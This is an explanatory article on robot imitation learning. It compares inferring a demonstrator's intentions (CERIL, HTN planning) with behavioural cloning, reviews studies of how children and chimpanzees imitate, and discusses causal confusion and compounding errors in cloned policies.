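# Imitation learning by causal explanation: how robots infer a demonstrator's intentions instead of copying actions

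## Copying actions and inferring intentions

Imitation learning methods let a robot acquire a skill from a demonstration rather than from a hand-written program. Katz (2017) points out in *A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning* that most industrial robots repeat one specialised routine, and that a trained roboticist must reprogram them for even a slightly altered task. A technician without that training could still show a robot what to do.

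A robot can use a demonstration in two ways. It can copy the teacher's actions, either by replaying them or by fitting a rule that predicts them, or it can infer the teacher's goal and plan its own actions to achieve it. According to Katz, much of the work in robotics up to 2017 focused on copying. The main example of inferring goals is CERIL (Cause-Effect Reasoning for Imitation Learning), a system Katz built at the University of Maryland that learns from a single demonstration.

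### One demonstration and a different dock

Katz's running example is a docking station for hard drives. Each slot in its drawer has a light that turns red when the drive is faulty and a switch that the operator must press before removing or inserting a drive. The teacher wants to discard a faulty drive in slot one. The teacher works in SMILE, a virtual tabletop where a person moves objects by clicking and dragging, and produces a record of ten events: grasp the drawer, move it, let go; press the switch of slot one to "off"; grasp the drive, move it to the discard bin, let go; grasp the drawer, move it back, let go. The right hand handles the drawer and the left hand does everything else.

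Now the robot faces a real dock. Slot one is empty, slots two and three hold drives, and the red light is at slot three.

A robot that replays the recorded trajectory opens the drawer, presses the switch for slot one, closes its gripper without grasping anything, moves its empty gripper to the bin and shuts the drawer. Its movements match the teacher's, but the faulty drive is still in the dock.

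A cloned policy's behavior is harder to predict. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The robot goes to slot three if training has produced the rule "press the switch beside the red light", but it may go to a different slot if the rule is "press the switch nearest the handle". Both rules fit the ten recorded events equally well.

A robot that infers intentions can store a shorter description than the full record of events. CERIL explains these ten events with four intentions: open the dock, set the switch to off, discard the drive, and close the dock. The robot can then make a new plan to carry them out. If slot three is awkward for the left arm, the plan can use the right arm or pass the drive from one gripper to the other, though the teacher did neither.

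The four intentions in the explanation still refer to drive one and switch one, so the robot needs a separate matching step to direct it to slot three. This step compares the teacher's scene with the new one, pairs the slot that had the red light with the slot that has it now, and substitutes the new names for the old. Katz wrote the matching rule on the premise that colours, shapes and part-whole relations matter more than positions, and adds that it could be changed. In a task that depended on position, such as "always empty the leftmost slot", the same rule could pick the wrong drive.

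### Behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of a teacher's actions, each paired with the state of the scene just before it: $(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots, (s_T, a_T)$. In the dock example, $T$ is ten, and each state $s_t$ describes where the objects are, what each hand holds and which lights are red.

Behavioural cloning treats these pairs as a supervised learning problem, of the same kind as labelling photographs. The state (in practice, whatever the robot can observe of it) is the input and the teacher's action is the label. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable:

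$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

With several demonstrations, the sum includes the pairs from all of them. Each term is at most zero, and is zero only when the policy gives the teacher's action a probability of one. A policy that gives each of the ten dock actions a probability of 0.9 scores about −1.05, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 scores about −6.93. If actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, and the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on the predicted action, maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared distances between the predicted actions and the teacher's.

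The sum measures only how well a policy agrees with the teacher in the states the teacher visited, not the outcome of the task. The policies "press the switch beside the red light" and "press the switch of slot one" therefore tie, since both give the right action with certainty on the recorded pairs and reach the maximum score of zero. More data can break the tie, because if the teacher repeats the job with the red light at slot two and then at slot four, a policy that always presses the switch of slot one scores badly on the new pairs. So cloning can produce the right behaviour in the second dock, but whether it does depends on how varied the demonstrations are and, where they fit several policies equally well, on which one the network happens to learn.

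### Intention, abduction and plan recognition

Katz uses "intention" to mean an aim that can cause a sequence of smaller aims and, at the lowest level, observable actions. For example, "discard the drive" is a label in a knowledge base, stored with what it can cause: grasp the drive, move it to the bin, release it. This definition doesn't assume any theory of the teacher's mind.

Inferring the label from the observed actions requires abduction, which is reasoning from effects to the causes that would best explain them, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Unlike a deduction, an abductive conclusion can be false even when every observation behind it is correct, because another cause might have had the same effects. In the dock example, CERIL found the explanation with "discard the drive" and another in which the teacher moved the drive to a free spot that happened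 to be in the bin. Both lead to the same behaviour here, but competing explanations can also lead to different behaviour. Jansen and Belpaeme (2006), in *A model for inferring the intention in imitation tasks*, consider this among the hardest problems in robot imitation, because almost any demonstration can be interpreted in several ways and the imitator cannot find out which one the teacher meant. Any system that infers intentions therefore needs some rule or further evidence for choosing among interpretations.

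Plan recognition, the inference of an agent's goals or plan from its observed actions, is a closely related problem that artificial intelligence researchers studied before roboticists did. They applied it to understanding stories and to dialogue between people and computers, but Katz found its use in robotic imitation largely unexplored. A program that follows a story only has to identify the goal, whereas a robot also has to act on it. Katz describes a recogniser by Saffar and colleagues that worked in real time from camera images and could identify a likely task before the person had completed it, but its builders never turned the inferred tasks back into motor commands.

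### Turning an intention into movements

CERIL makes that return trip with hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks tasks into subtasks by stored recipes and backtracks when a recipe fails. At the bottom are primitive operators. Katz writes such an operator as a function

$$o : S \times X^{*} \to S \cup \{\text{Failure}\}$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states and $X^{*}$ the set of all lists of parameter values, such as which arm and which object. Given a state and its parameters, the operator returns the state that should follow, or Failure if the action is impossible there. Recipes higher up return a list of subtasks instead of a new state. One task may have several recipes, and this is what gives the planner something to fall back on.

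The University of Maryland's *Supplemental Information* on the project lists the recipes for the dock, including two for pressing a switch. The robot can press the switch directly, or put down whatever its gripper is holding and then press it. Suppose the gripper already holds a spare drive, the task is to switch off slot three, and the planner tries the shorter recipe first.

1. The planner expands "press the switch" into the direct press.
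2. The direct press needs an empty gripper. The gripper holds the spare, so the result is Failure.
3. The planner abandons this branch and restores the state from which it started.
4. It expands "press the switch" by the other recipe: move the held object to a free spot, then press directly.
5. The move breaks down further, through several layers, into an arm motion toward the free spot and the opening of the gripper. In the planner's model of the scene, the spare now lies on the table and the gripper is empty.
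6. The direct press now succeeds. It breaks down into moving the arm above the switch, closing the fingers, lowering the arm to push, and opening the fingers again.

The planner returns the primitive steps from the successful branch as its plan. The search runs on a model, so the robot's arm doesn't move until the plan is complete. The teacher pressed the switch with an empty hand and never put a spare drive on the table. The planner derives the step of putting the drive down from the recipe and the state of the new scene.

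Part of what looks like generalisation from one demonstration is knowledge that a person wrote into the recipes beforehand. Katz acknowledges as a drawback of HTN planning that whoever writes the recipes has to construct the whole hierarchy by hand, and so does most of the reasoning that the planner later appears to perform. If that person had forgotten that a gripper might be full, the search above would have ended at step 3 with no plan.

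### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers use "causal" in imitation learning for two different relations, and the difference matters when comparing their claims.

In one use, the causes are features of the scene and the effect is the teacher's choice of action. *CIVIL* ("Causal and Intuitive Visual Imitation Learning", 2025) gives the example of a robot that should learn to go to a cup but might instead learn to go beside a nearby bowl, which was in the scene but was not why the person moved there. *CIVIL* lets the teacher mark the features that mattered, using physical markers and instructions in ordinary language, and then trains a policy that maps those features to the demonstrated actions. In the dock example, the corresponding question is whether the teacher picked slot one because of its red light or its position.

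In CERIL's causal relations, an intention causes a sequence of actions. For example, the intention to discard a drive causes the grasp, the move and the release. Katz deliberately defines the relation loosely. An intention may cause a given sequence but doesn't have to, because other sequences can carry out the same intention. When it does cause the sequence, it causes every action in it, in order.

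A robot can learn the demonstrator's aim without learning which features matter, or the reverse. If it has learned that the red light matters but doesn't know the aim, it may reach for slot three and get stuck because its gripper is full. If it has the right aim but the wrong feature, it handles the drive correctly but discards a healthy one. CERIL uses abduction to infer only the aim, and relies on a fixed matching rule instead of inferring which features matter. The vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse, because *CIVIL* also describes its markers and instructions as a way to teach robots the "true intentions" behind actions. In *CIVIL* the teacher points out the causes, and in CERIL a programmer writes them down, so neither system discovers them by experiment.

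### New situations and new tasks

"Generalise" can refer to new situations or new tasks. A new situation is the demonstrated task in a scene with different objects, positions or starting conditions, such as the dock with its red light at slot three. A new task is a goal, or a combination of goals, that nobody demonstrated. For instance, after watching a teacher discard a faulty drive, the robot has to sort the healthy drives by colour.

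Katz's claim of generalisation to "new situations" is accurate, because the robot achieves the teacher's goal with new actions. The University of Maryland's videos show a robot replacing a different faulty drive from the one in the demonstration, and stacking toy blocks into the letters U and M from a different starting arrangement. The robot also hands a drive from one gripper to the other, which the teacher did not do.

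New tasks are harder for any method that starts from a demonstration, because a record of someone discarding a drive is evidence about the goal of discarding a drive. The record may also contain pieces that would serve another goal, but that goal has to come from somewhere else, and something has to assemble the pieces. *Action Rule Induction from Cause-Effect Pairs Learned through Robot-Teacher Interaction* (Agostini, Celaya, Torras and colleagues, 2008) illustrates both requirements on a very small scale. A robot arm slides boxes around a grid of nine cells to bring one marked box to a goal cell. A teacher tells it which moves to make, and from each move the robot forms a rule consisting of preconditions, an action and an expected outcome. As a first approximation, the preconditions are whatever was true before the move and false after it, and the outcome is the reverse.

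The teacher taught the robot to move the marked box from cell 7 to cell 0, and later from cell 5 to cell 4. The experimenters then added boxes to the grid and asked the robot to move the marked box from cell 5 to cell 0. No single rule covered the request. The planner found a rule for getting from 5 to 4 and joined it to the part of the earlier lesson that led from 4 to 0, and the arm carried out the result. Nobody had demonstrated that combination, so it counts as a new task by the definition above. It was a modest one, because the goal was again to put a marked box in a cell, and a person stated that goal explicitly. The robot could combine the lessons because it had stored what each action achieves, and a planner can search over outcomes but not over a bare record of movements.

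The same experiment shows how such reuse can go wrong. In one lesson the arm pushed a row of boxes, and one cell was full both before and after the push, so the robot left it out of the rule's preconditions. When the robot later applied the rule with that cell in a different state, the push had an unexpected result, and the teacher had to explain which condition was missing. One observation is rarely enough to determine which parts of a scene an action depends on. CERIL avoids this problem because a programmer supplies the relations in advance.

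### Early systems

The first work on imitation in robotics was probably a system that Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue reported in 1989, according to Chella, Dindo and Gaglio (2008) in *Learning through Observation and Imitation*. Much of the work that followed aimed to reproduce movements closely. Katz's survey includes studies in which a person guides a robot's arm by hand to rearrange blocks, and another in which people steer a humanoid's walk with foot-operated joysticks. Such methods can allow for some change in the scene. Wu and colleagues recorded a single demonstration with markers on the objects and the teacher's hand, and when the objects had moved, they warped the recorded path to fit the new layout. In the second dock, a warped path might bring the gripper to slot three if something had already established that slot three now corresponds to slot one, but it would not make the gripper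 put down a spare drive on the way.

By the mid-2000s, several groups were also trying to extract goals from demonstrations. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2005), in *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot*, divided the problem into "what to imitate" and "how to imitate", and took their test from a well-known experiment in developmental psychology. Jansen and Belpaeme drew on the same field. In their *A computational model of intention reading in imitation* (2006), the imitator makes repeated attempts instead of learning from a single demonstration, and the demonstrator decides whether each attempt counts as the same thing. This deals with the ambiguity of demonstrations because the demonstrator knows the goal. According to Katz, the model needed on the order of hundreds of demonstrations, which a computer program generated, and it operated on symbols in simple two-dimensional worlds.

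Chella and colleagues built a robot that stores the scenes it has watched and matches each new scene to the most similar stored one. It sorts the objects into those the teacher handled or used as reference points, those that started close to them, and those that had no part in the task. The researchers recognized that replay fails because the same movements in a different arrangement give the wrong result. Yet once their robot has matched the objects, it repeats the demonstrated sequence of grasps and releases on the new ones. Keeping the same plan is enough for sliding blocks about a table, but would not be for a robot whose left arm cannot reach the slot. *A Cognitive Framework for Imitation Learning* (Chella, Dindo and Infantino, 2006) describes an earlier version of the architecture, which ran on an industrial arm with a humanlike hand.

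In *Robot Learning Manipulation Action Plans by "Watching" Unconstrained Videos from the World Wide Web*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2015) set out to obtain sequences of elementary actions from ordinary online video. This line of work borrows from linguistics and treats a demonstration like a sentence. A grammar specifies how small actions combine into larger ones, and a parser recovers the resulting tree. The tree has the same shape as CERIL's hierarchy of intentions, and Katz acknowledges the influence. Katz claims that CERIL adds the ability, after one demonstration, to reach the same goals through a substantially different sequence of low-level actions.

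## How children decide what to imitate

Several researchers who want robots to infer intentions argue from the example of people, especially small children. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) starts from the finding that 18-month-olds can work out what an adult meant to do even when the adult fails. That finding is still a fairly good reason to build such robots. Researchers in the same tradition have also found that children copy many actions that no sensible goal would require.

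Psychologists use "emulation" to mean using one's own means to reproduce the result of another person's action, and "imitation" to mean copying how the person acted as well as the result. By these definitions, CERIL mostly emulates, since it keeps the teacher's goals but replaces the teacher's movements with its own.

### Finishing what the adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995) reported this finding in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*. He tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five toys built in his laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick.

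One group watched an adult perform the right act on each toy three times. Another group saw three failures, in which the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell or the stick came down beside the button. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or expression. One control group saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the act, and the other saw no handling at all. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

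Children who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended act in 80 percent of trials (40 of 50), against 76 percent (38 of 50) for those who had seen it succeed. The rate was 20 percent among children who had seen the objects handled aimlessly and 24 percent among those who had seen no demonstration. The toddlers who had watched failures took 5.1 seconds on average, against 4.0 for those who had watched success. This difference was not statistically significant, and the toddlers did not find the act by trial and error. A policy cloned from the failed attempts would have learned to reproduce the failed movements, such as the hand slipping.

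Meltzoff tested another sixty toddlers to see whether they could infer the goal from the motion alone. Half of them watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and 60 percent of these children then pulled it apart themselves. The other half watched mechanical pincers make the same pull and slip off in the same way, and only 10 percent of them then pulled the dumbbell apart. He left open whether children of this age think of mental states as causing people's actions, or have a simpler notion that later develops into this idea.

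In Meltzoff's control group that saw aimless handling, the adult did things like push the two ends of the dumbbell inwards, which accomplished nothing. Nine of the ten children copied at least one such act, while only two of the thirty children in the other groups did so. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka think these nine children imitated what they understood the adult's intention to be. That may be right, but if any act a child copies counts as an intention the child inferred, the experiment can no longer distinguish inferring intentions from copying actions.

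Most plan recognition programs also cannot interpret failed attempts like these. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka point out that programs which match actions against a library of stored plans cannot account for a sequence that fails. CERIL's knowledge base is such a library, so CERIL would recognize a grasp, a pull and a slip as an attempt to take the dumbbell apart only if a programmer had stored that sequence under that intention.

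### The head touch

In an experiment by Meltzoff, an adult lit up a box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and concluded that the forehead must have some advantage.

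In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues, infants watched an adult touch a lamp with her head. In one condition, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. In the other, her hands were free. When the infants came back a week later, 69 percent of those who had seen free hands used their heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen occupied hands. Gergely and colleagues explained the difference by a principle of rational action, which holds that people expect an agent to use the most efficient means its circumstances allow. The adult holding the blanket had a reason to use her head that didn't apply to the infants, because their hands were free.

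*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier conference version of the 2002 paper, lists 13 infants in the hands-free condition and 14 in the other, and gives slightly different rates, 75 and 27 percent. With groups of that size, the rates in the 2002 paper correspond to nine infants and three, so the difference between the conditions is about six children. Every infant in both conditions also touched the lamp with a hand at least once. Of the twelve who used their heads, nine had already lit the lamp by hand, so they did not need the head touch to reach the goal. Gergely and colleagues suggested that the infants might have been reminding the adult of her funny action, or trying to find out what was good about it.

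Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (2011) rejected the rational account, although Bekkering had helped propose it. They argued that infants copy a movement more readily the closer it is to one they can make themselves. An infant who touches a lamp with its forehead usually leans on the table with its hands. An adult whose hands are wrapped in a blanket shows a movement the infant cannot easily match, so the infant can copy her less often without reasoning about her circumstances. In a later version of the test, experimenters made the movement easy to match in both conditions, and 14-month-olds copied it equally often whether or not it looked efficient. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) is among the critiques of this motor account.

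Distraction is another possible explanation. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication that kept the original conditions and added two. When the experimenters put two red smiley faces on the table beforehand, copying in the hands-free condition dropped considerably. When they gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket, copying in the hands-occupied condition rose to around 70 percent. If infants were imitating rationally, more time to see that the adult's hands were busy should, if anything, have lowered that rate.

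Some evidence still favours the rational account. Twelve-month-olds copy an adult's odd method more often when the adult chose it freely than when a barrier forced the choice, and that task had no blanket to distract them. But the head-touch result alone is weak evidence that infants reason about a demonstrator's constraints. Meltzoff's experiment with failed attempts is better evidence that children infer goals, because the children did something different from the movement they had watched.

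### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, gave chimpanzees and children the same puzzle box. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top, poked a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to fish out a reward. Poking the stick into the top was useless because a barrier inside kept it from reaching the reward. One version of the box was opaque and the other clear, so the barrier was visible only in the clear one.

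Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Six started with the opaque box and put a median of 59 percent of their stick insertions into the useless top hole. When they switched to the clear box, the median fell to 6 percent. The other six started with the clear box and had a median of zero. They still largely ignored the top hole when they moved to the opaque box, so they seem to have applied what they had seen of how the clear box worked.

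Sixteen children aged three and four behaved differently. Those who began with the opaque box put a median of 71 percent of their insertions into the useless top hole, and then 80 percent with the clear box, but the change was not significant. The experimenters had tried to remove any pressure to conform. Children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, so the demonstrator told later participants to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room. A camera hidden behind some toys showed that they still used the top hole.

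Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave over-imitation its name and tried to stop it. They trained children between three and five to spot an adult's unnecessary actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied unnecessary actions on new objects, even after the adult told them to copy only the necessary ones. Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how the object works, which would make over-imitation a mistaken causal inference.

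The causal explanation does not easily account for some results from older children. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the objects were familiar and hard to misunderstand, yet 62 percent of the children copied an unnecessary step at least once, and copying increased with age. Afterwards, the children who had copied a step rated it as sillier than those who had not, so they apparently copied it knowing it was pointless. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a normative explanation that fits such children better, in which the imitator believes everyone ought to do the task the way it was demonstrated.

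A wish to please the demonstrator cannot fully explain why people copy useless steps either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports an experiment on zoo visitors who did not know they were being studied. They watched a stranger get a reward out of a transparent box once, using some visibly useless steps, and then walk away. Most of the children and most of the adults repeated the useless steps. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites evidence that adults may copy such steps even more faithfully than preschoolers.

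Causal misjudgement probably still explains part of overimitation. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied less when the adult used different tools for the useless and useful steps. A child who is judging what a tool does might well be misled when one tool does both, but the number of tools should not matter to a child who is only following a convention.

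### Three weights

Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, asked how much of this a simple program could reproduce. Their simulated learner scores each possible action in three ways. $Q_B$ is its own preference, which favours saving energy. $Q_E$ is how likely the action is to bring about the final state of the demonstration. $Q_I$ is how well the action serves the goal most likely to have produced what the demonstrator did, and that goal can include performing a particular action for its own sake. The learner takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

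$$Q_{\text{out}} = \lambda_B Q_B + \lambda_E Q_E + \lambda_I Q_I, \qquad \lambda_B + \lambda_E + \lambda_I = 1$$

The paper illustrates the scores with two actions that lead to the same state. Applied to the head touch, they look like this when the adult's hands are free:

| Score | Head | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Own preference, $Q_B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Observed effect, $Q_E$ | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred intention, $Q_I$ | 1 | 0 |

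The hand scores zero on intention because the adult could have used her hands and didn't. With weights of 0.2 for preference, 0.7 for effect and 0.1 for intention, the head totals 0.8 and the hand 0.9, so the learner emulates. If the weights are instead 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the head still totals 0.8 but the hand drops to 0.4, so the learner imitates. With these scores, the learner switches to imitation when the intention weight $\lambda_I$ exceeds the preference weight $\lambda_B$.

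If the adult's hands are occupied, she has no alternative to using her head, so her behaviour is not evidence that she wanted to use it. The intention scores tie, and the learner follows its own preference for using the hand. In the simulations, the program broke ties between goals at random, so some runs still copied the head touch when the hands were occupied, but fewer than in the hands-free condition. The learner does not need to believe that using the forehead has an advantage, a belief Gergely and colleagues had attributed to the infants in their study.

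For the puzzle box, Lopes and colleagues varied what the learner knows. With the clear box, the learner knows that it can get the reward through the front hole alone. It goes straight to that hole when the effect has most of the weight. As the weight on intention rises, it pokes the top hole more often, because the demonstrator chose the long way when a short one was available. The learner behaves like the chimpanzees when the intention weight is low and like the children when it is high. With the opaque box, the learner knows only the route it saw, so it uses both holes whatever the weights.

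They also ran the head-touch simulation with no weight on the effect. As the weight on intention rose from zero, the learner first did nothing, then touched the lamp with its hand, and finally used its head. The middle stage looks the same as emulation, even though the effect itself had no weight. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single action what the imitator was trying to reproduce.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers listed by hand the states and actions the learner could consider, and they offer no method for choosing the weights. They acknowledge that the model does not explain why children should care about steps with no apparent effect, since the intention weight is just set high. The model does show that emulation and over-imitation need not come from separate mechanisms.

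### When copying is the better bet

People can infer what a demonstrator was trying to do, but they also copy steps they have no causal reason to copy. The evidence for both findings provides little information about new tasks, because the children used the same toys and boxes they had seen in the demonstration and worked towards the same goals. Human evidence on the tasks CERIL learned comes from only five people.

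The opaque box may offer the more useful lesson for a robot. Even the chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see inside the box, and they were right to, since nothing they could observe distinguished it from a necessary one. The switch on the hard-drive dock is similar, since pressing it does not move the drive towards the bin. A robot that inferred only that the faulty drive should end up in the bin would not press the switch. Without CERIL's stored intention of switching off, a robot would do better to copy the press until it had some evidence that the step was unnecessary.

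## What behavioural cloning learns, and where it fails

A robot that copies a teacher pressing the switch also has to learn what should prompt it to press. Behavioural cloning relies on whatever regularities the recordings contain, and some of these hold only while the teacher is in control. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed how a policy can learn such a regularity, predict the teacher's actions almost perfectly and still fail at the task.

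### The brake light

In one illustration, two versions of a network learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One is trained on images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the version without the dashboard drives well on the road. The version with the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

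A policy can predict a driver's actions accurately and still drive badly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver presses the brake twice and releases it twice. A policy that brakes exactly when the brake light is already on is wrong only on the four frames where the driver changes action, so it is 99.6 percent accurate. When the policy drives, the car starts with the light off. The light can't come on until the policy brakes, so the car never brakes.

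De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from experts trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In one version of each task, the policy could also see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a symbol on the screen. In the other version, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no symbol.

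All the policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. The scores of policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it drove worse, with a distance score of 145 against 269 and an average of 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, but these varied so widely across trials that the collision figures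 alone would be weak evidence.

### Testing which features matter

Masking the dashboard works if someone already knows that the light is the problem, but the recordings alone may not reveal this. In the MountainCar demonstrations, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature carried about the expert's current action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which was not a cause, carried 0.654. After they controlled for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and a standard method for discovering causes from passive data would have identified none of the three as a cause.

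Their remedy was to train a policy for every possible answer and then experiment. If the state has $n$ features, and each either influences the expert or doesn't, there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. That makes 8 graphs for MountainCar with its three features, and 16,384 for Hopper with 14. A single network represents all the policies:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $X$ is the list of features and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros. Multiplying them item by item masks features by setting them to zero wherever $G$ has a zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a masked feature from one whose value was already zero. During training, $G$ changes at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's actions from every subset of features.

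To choose between the candidates, the robot can pick a $G$, follow the corresponding policy for an episode and record the total score. Trying all 16,384 candidates in Hopper would take too long, so the method assumes that each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features. A linear regression estimates these amounts from the episodes so far, and the next choice of $G$ favours the features that seem to help. Alternatively, the robot can collect states in which the candidate policies disagree most, such as a lit brake light on an empty road, and ask the expert what to do there.

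In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the true causes. The method that runs policies needed tens of episodes, while GAIL, a rival imitation method, needed about 1,500 in Hopper. The method that queries the expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which repeatedly runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and retrains. To earn similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

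The Atari games were harder because a screen has no ready-made list of features, so the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, running candidate policies then removed all of the harm caused by showing the previous action. In Enduro it removed some of the harm, and asking the expert didn't work in any of the games. The method also depends on the features being separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features by a random rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 when they ran policies and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert.

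Both methods need information that the demonstrations do not contain. At the hard-drive dock, someone would have to check after each attempt whether the right drive had reached the bin, or stay available to answer questions. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in fairly simple, synthetic settings.

### Hidden causes or unfamiliar states

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that the failure occurs but dispute de Haan's explanation of it. In causal statistics, confounding means that two things go together for a reason other than one affecting the other, usually a common cause missing from the data. They argue that nothing was missing from the data in de Haan's experiments, and that cloning would have found the right rule given unlimited demonstrations covering every kind of state.

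They blame covariate shift instead, a difference between the states in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts. A policy's actions affect its later inputs. If it has learned to repeat the previous action and brakes once by mistake, its next input includes a braking action and it brakes again. It soon reaches states that the expert rarely visited, where it has had little chance to learn what to do. On this view, the brake light is an especially visible case of a general problem with cloning.

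Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning performs better than its reputation suggests. They tested it on seven common control benchmarks, with 25 expert demonstrations each. It scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 in MountainCar, 3,258 against 3,554 in Hopper and 4,605 against 4,487 in HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was in Ant, at 3,353 against 4,186, where scores varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues had also found that cloning does well when the previous action is hidden, so good scores on the ordinary benchmarks do not refute their findings. But Spencer and colleagues say they got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning.

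Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake-light problem as a special case of hidden confounding, with the road hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Whether the hazard is hidden depends on what the recording captures. If it shows the pedestrian, more varied driving data can in principle correct the policy. If the driver brakes on hearing a siren and the recording has no sound, more recordings of the same kind won't help, and Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning fails in that case.

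### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a limit on how much damage covariate shift can do. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost a policy is expected to incur over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. If the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in states the expert visits, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

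One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound on the extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. The total cost of a 100-step run can never exceed 100, so this bound adds no information. The bound is informative only when it is below $T$, which requires an error rate below $1/T$. With an error rate of 0.001, it drops to 10.

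A calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a better sense of the likely loss. Suppose that the first mistake leaves the robot lost for the rest of the run. The probability that this happens at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, including the one with the mistake. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

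For the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.01, the expected loss is about 37 steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, it would be one. The other 36 or so are lost because the robot cannot recover from a mistake.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) notes that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. DAgger avoids this where mistakes are recoverable, because the expert shows the learner what to do after going wrong. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the long-run cost, the bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$. Spencer and colleagues derive a similar limit for plain cloning when the demonstrations already cover the states the learner reaches. If the learner is never more than $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in any state, the extra cost is at most $CuT\varepsilon$.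 With $C = 5$, $u = 1$ and the numbers above, that is 5 steps instead of 100. They also propose using a simulator to correct for the shift, giving more weight to the demonstrated states that the learner visits most often, though this cannot help in states the expert never visited.

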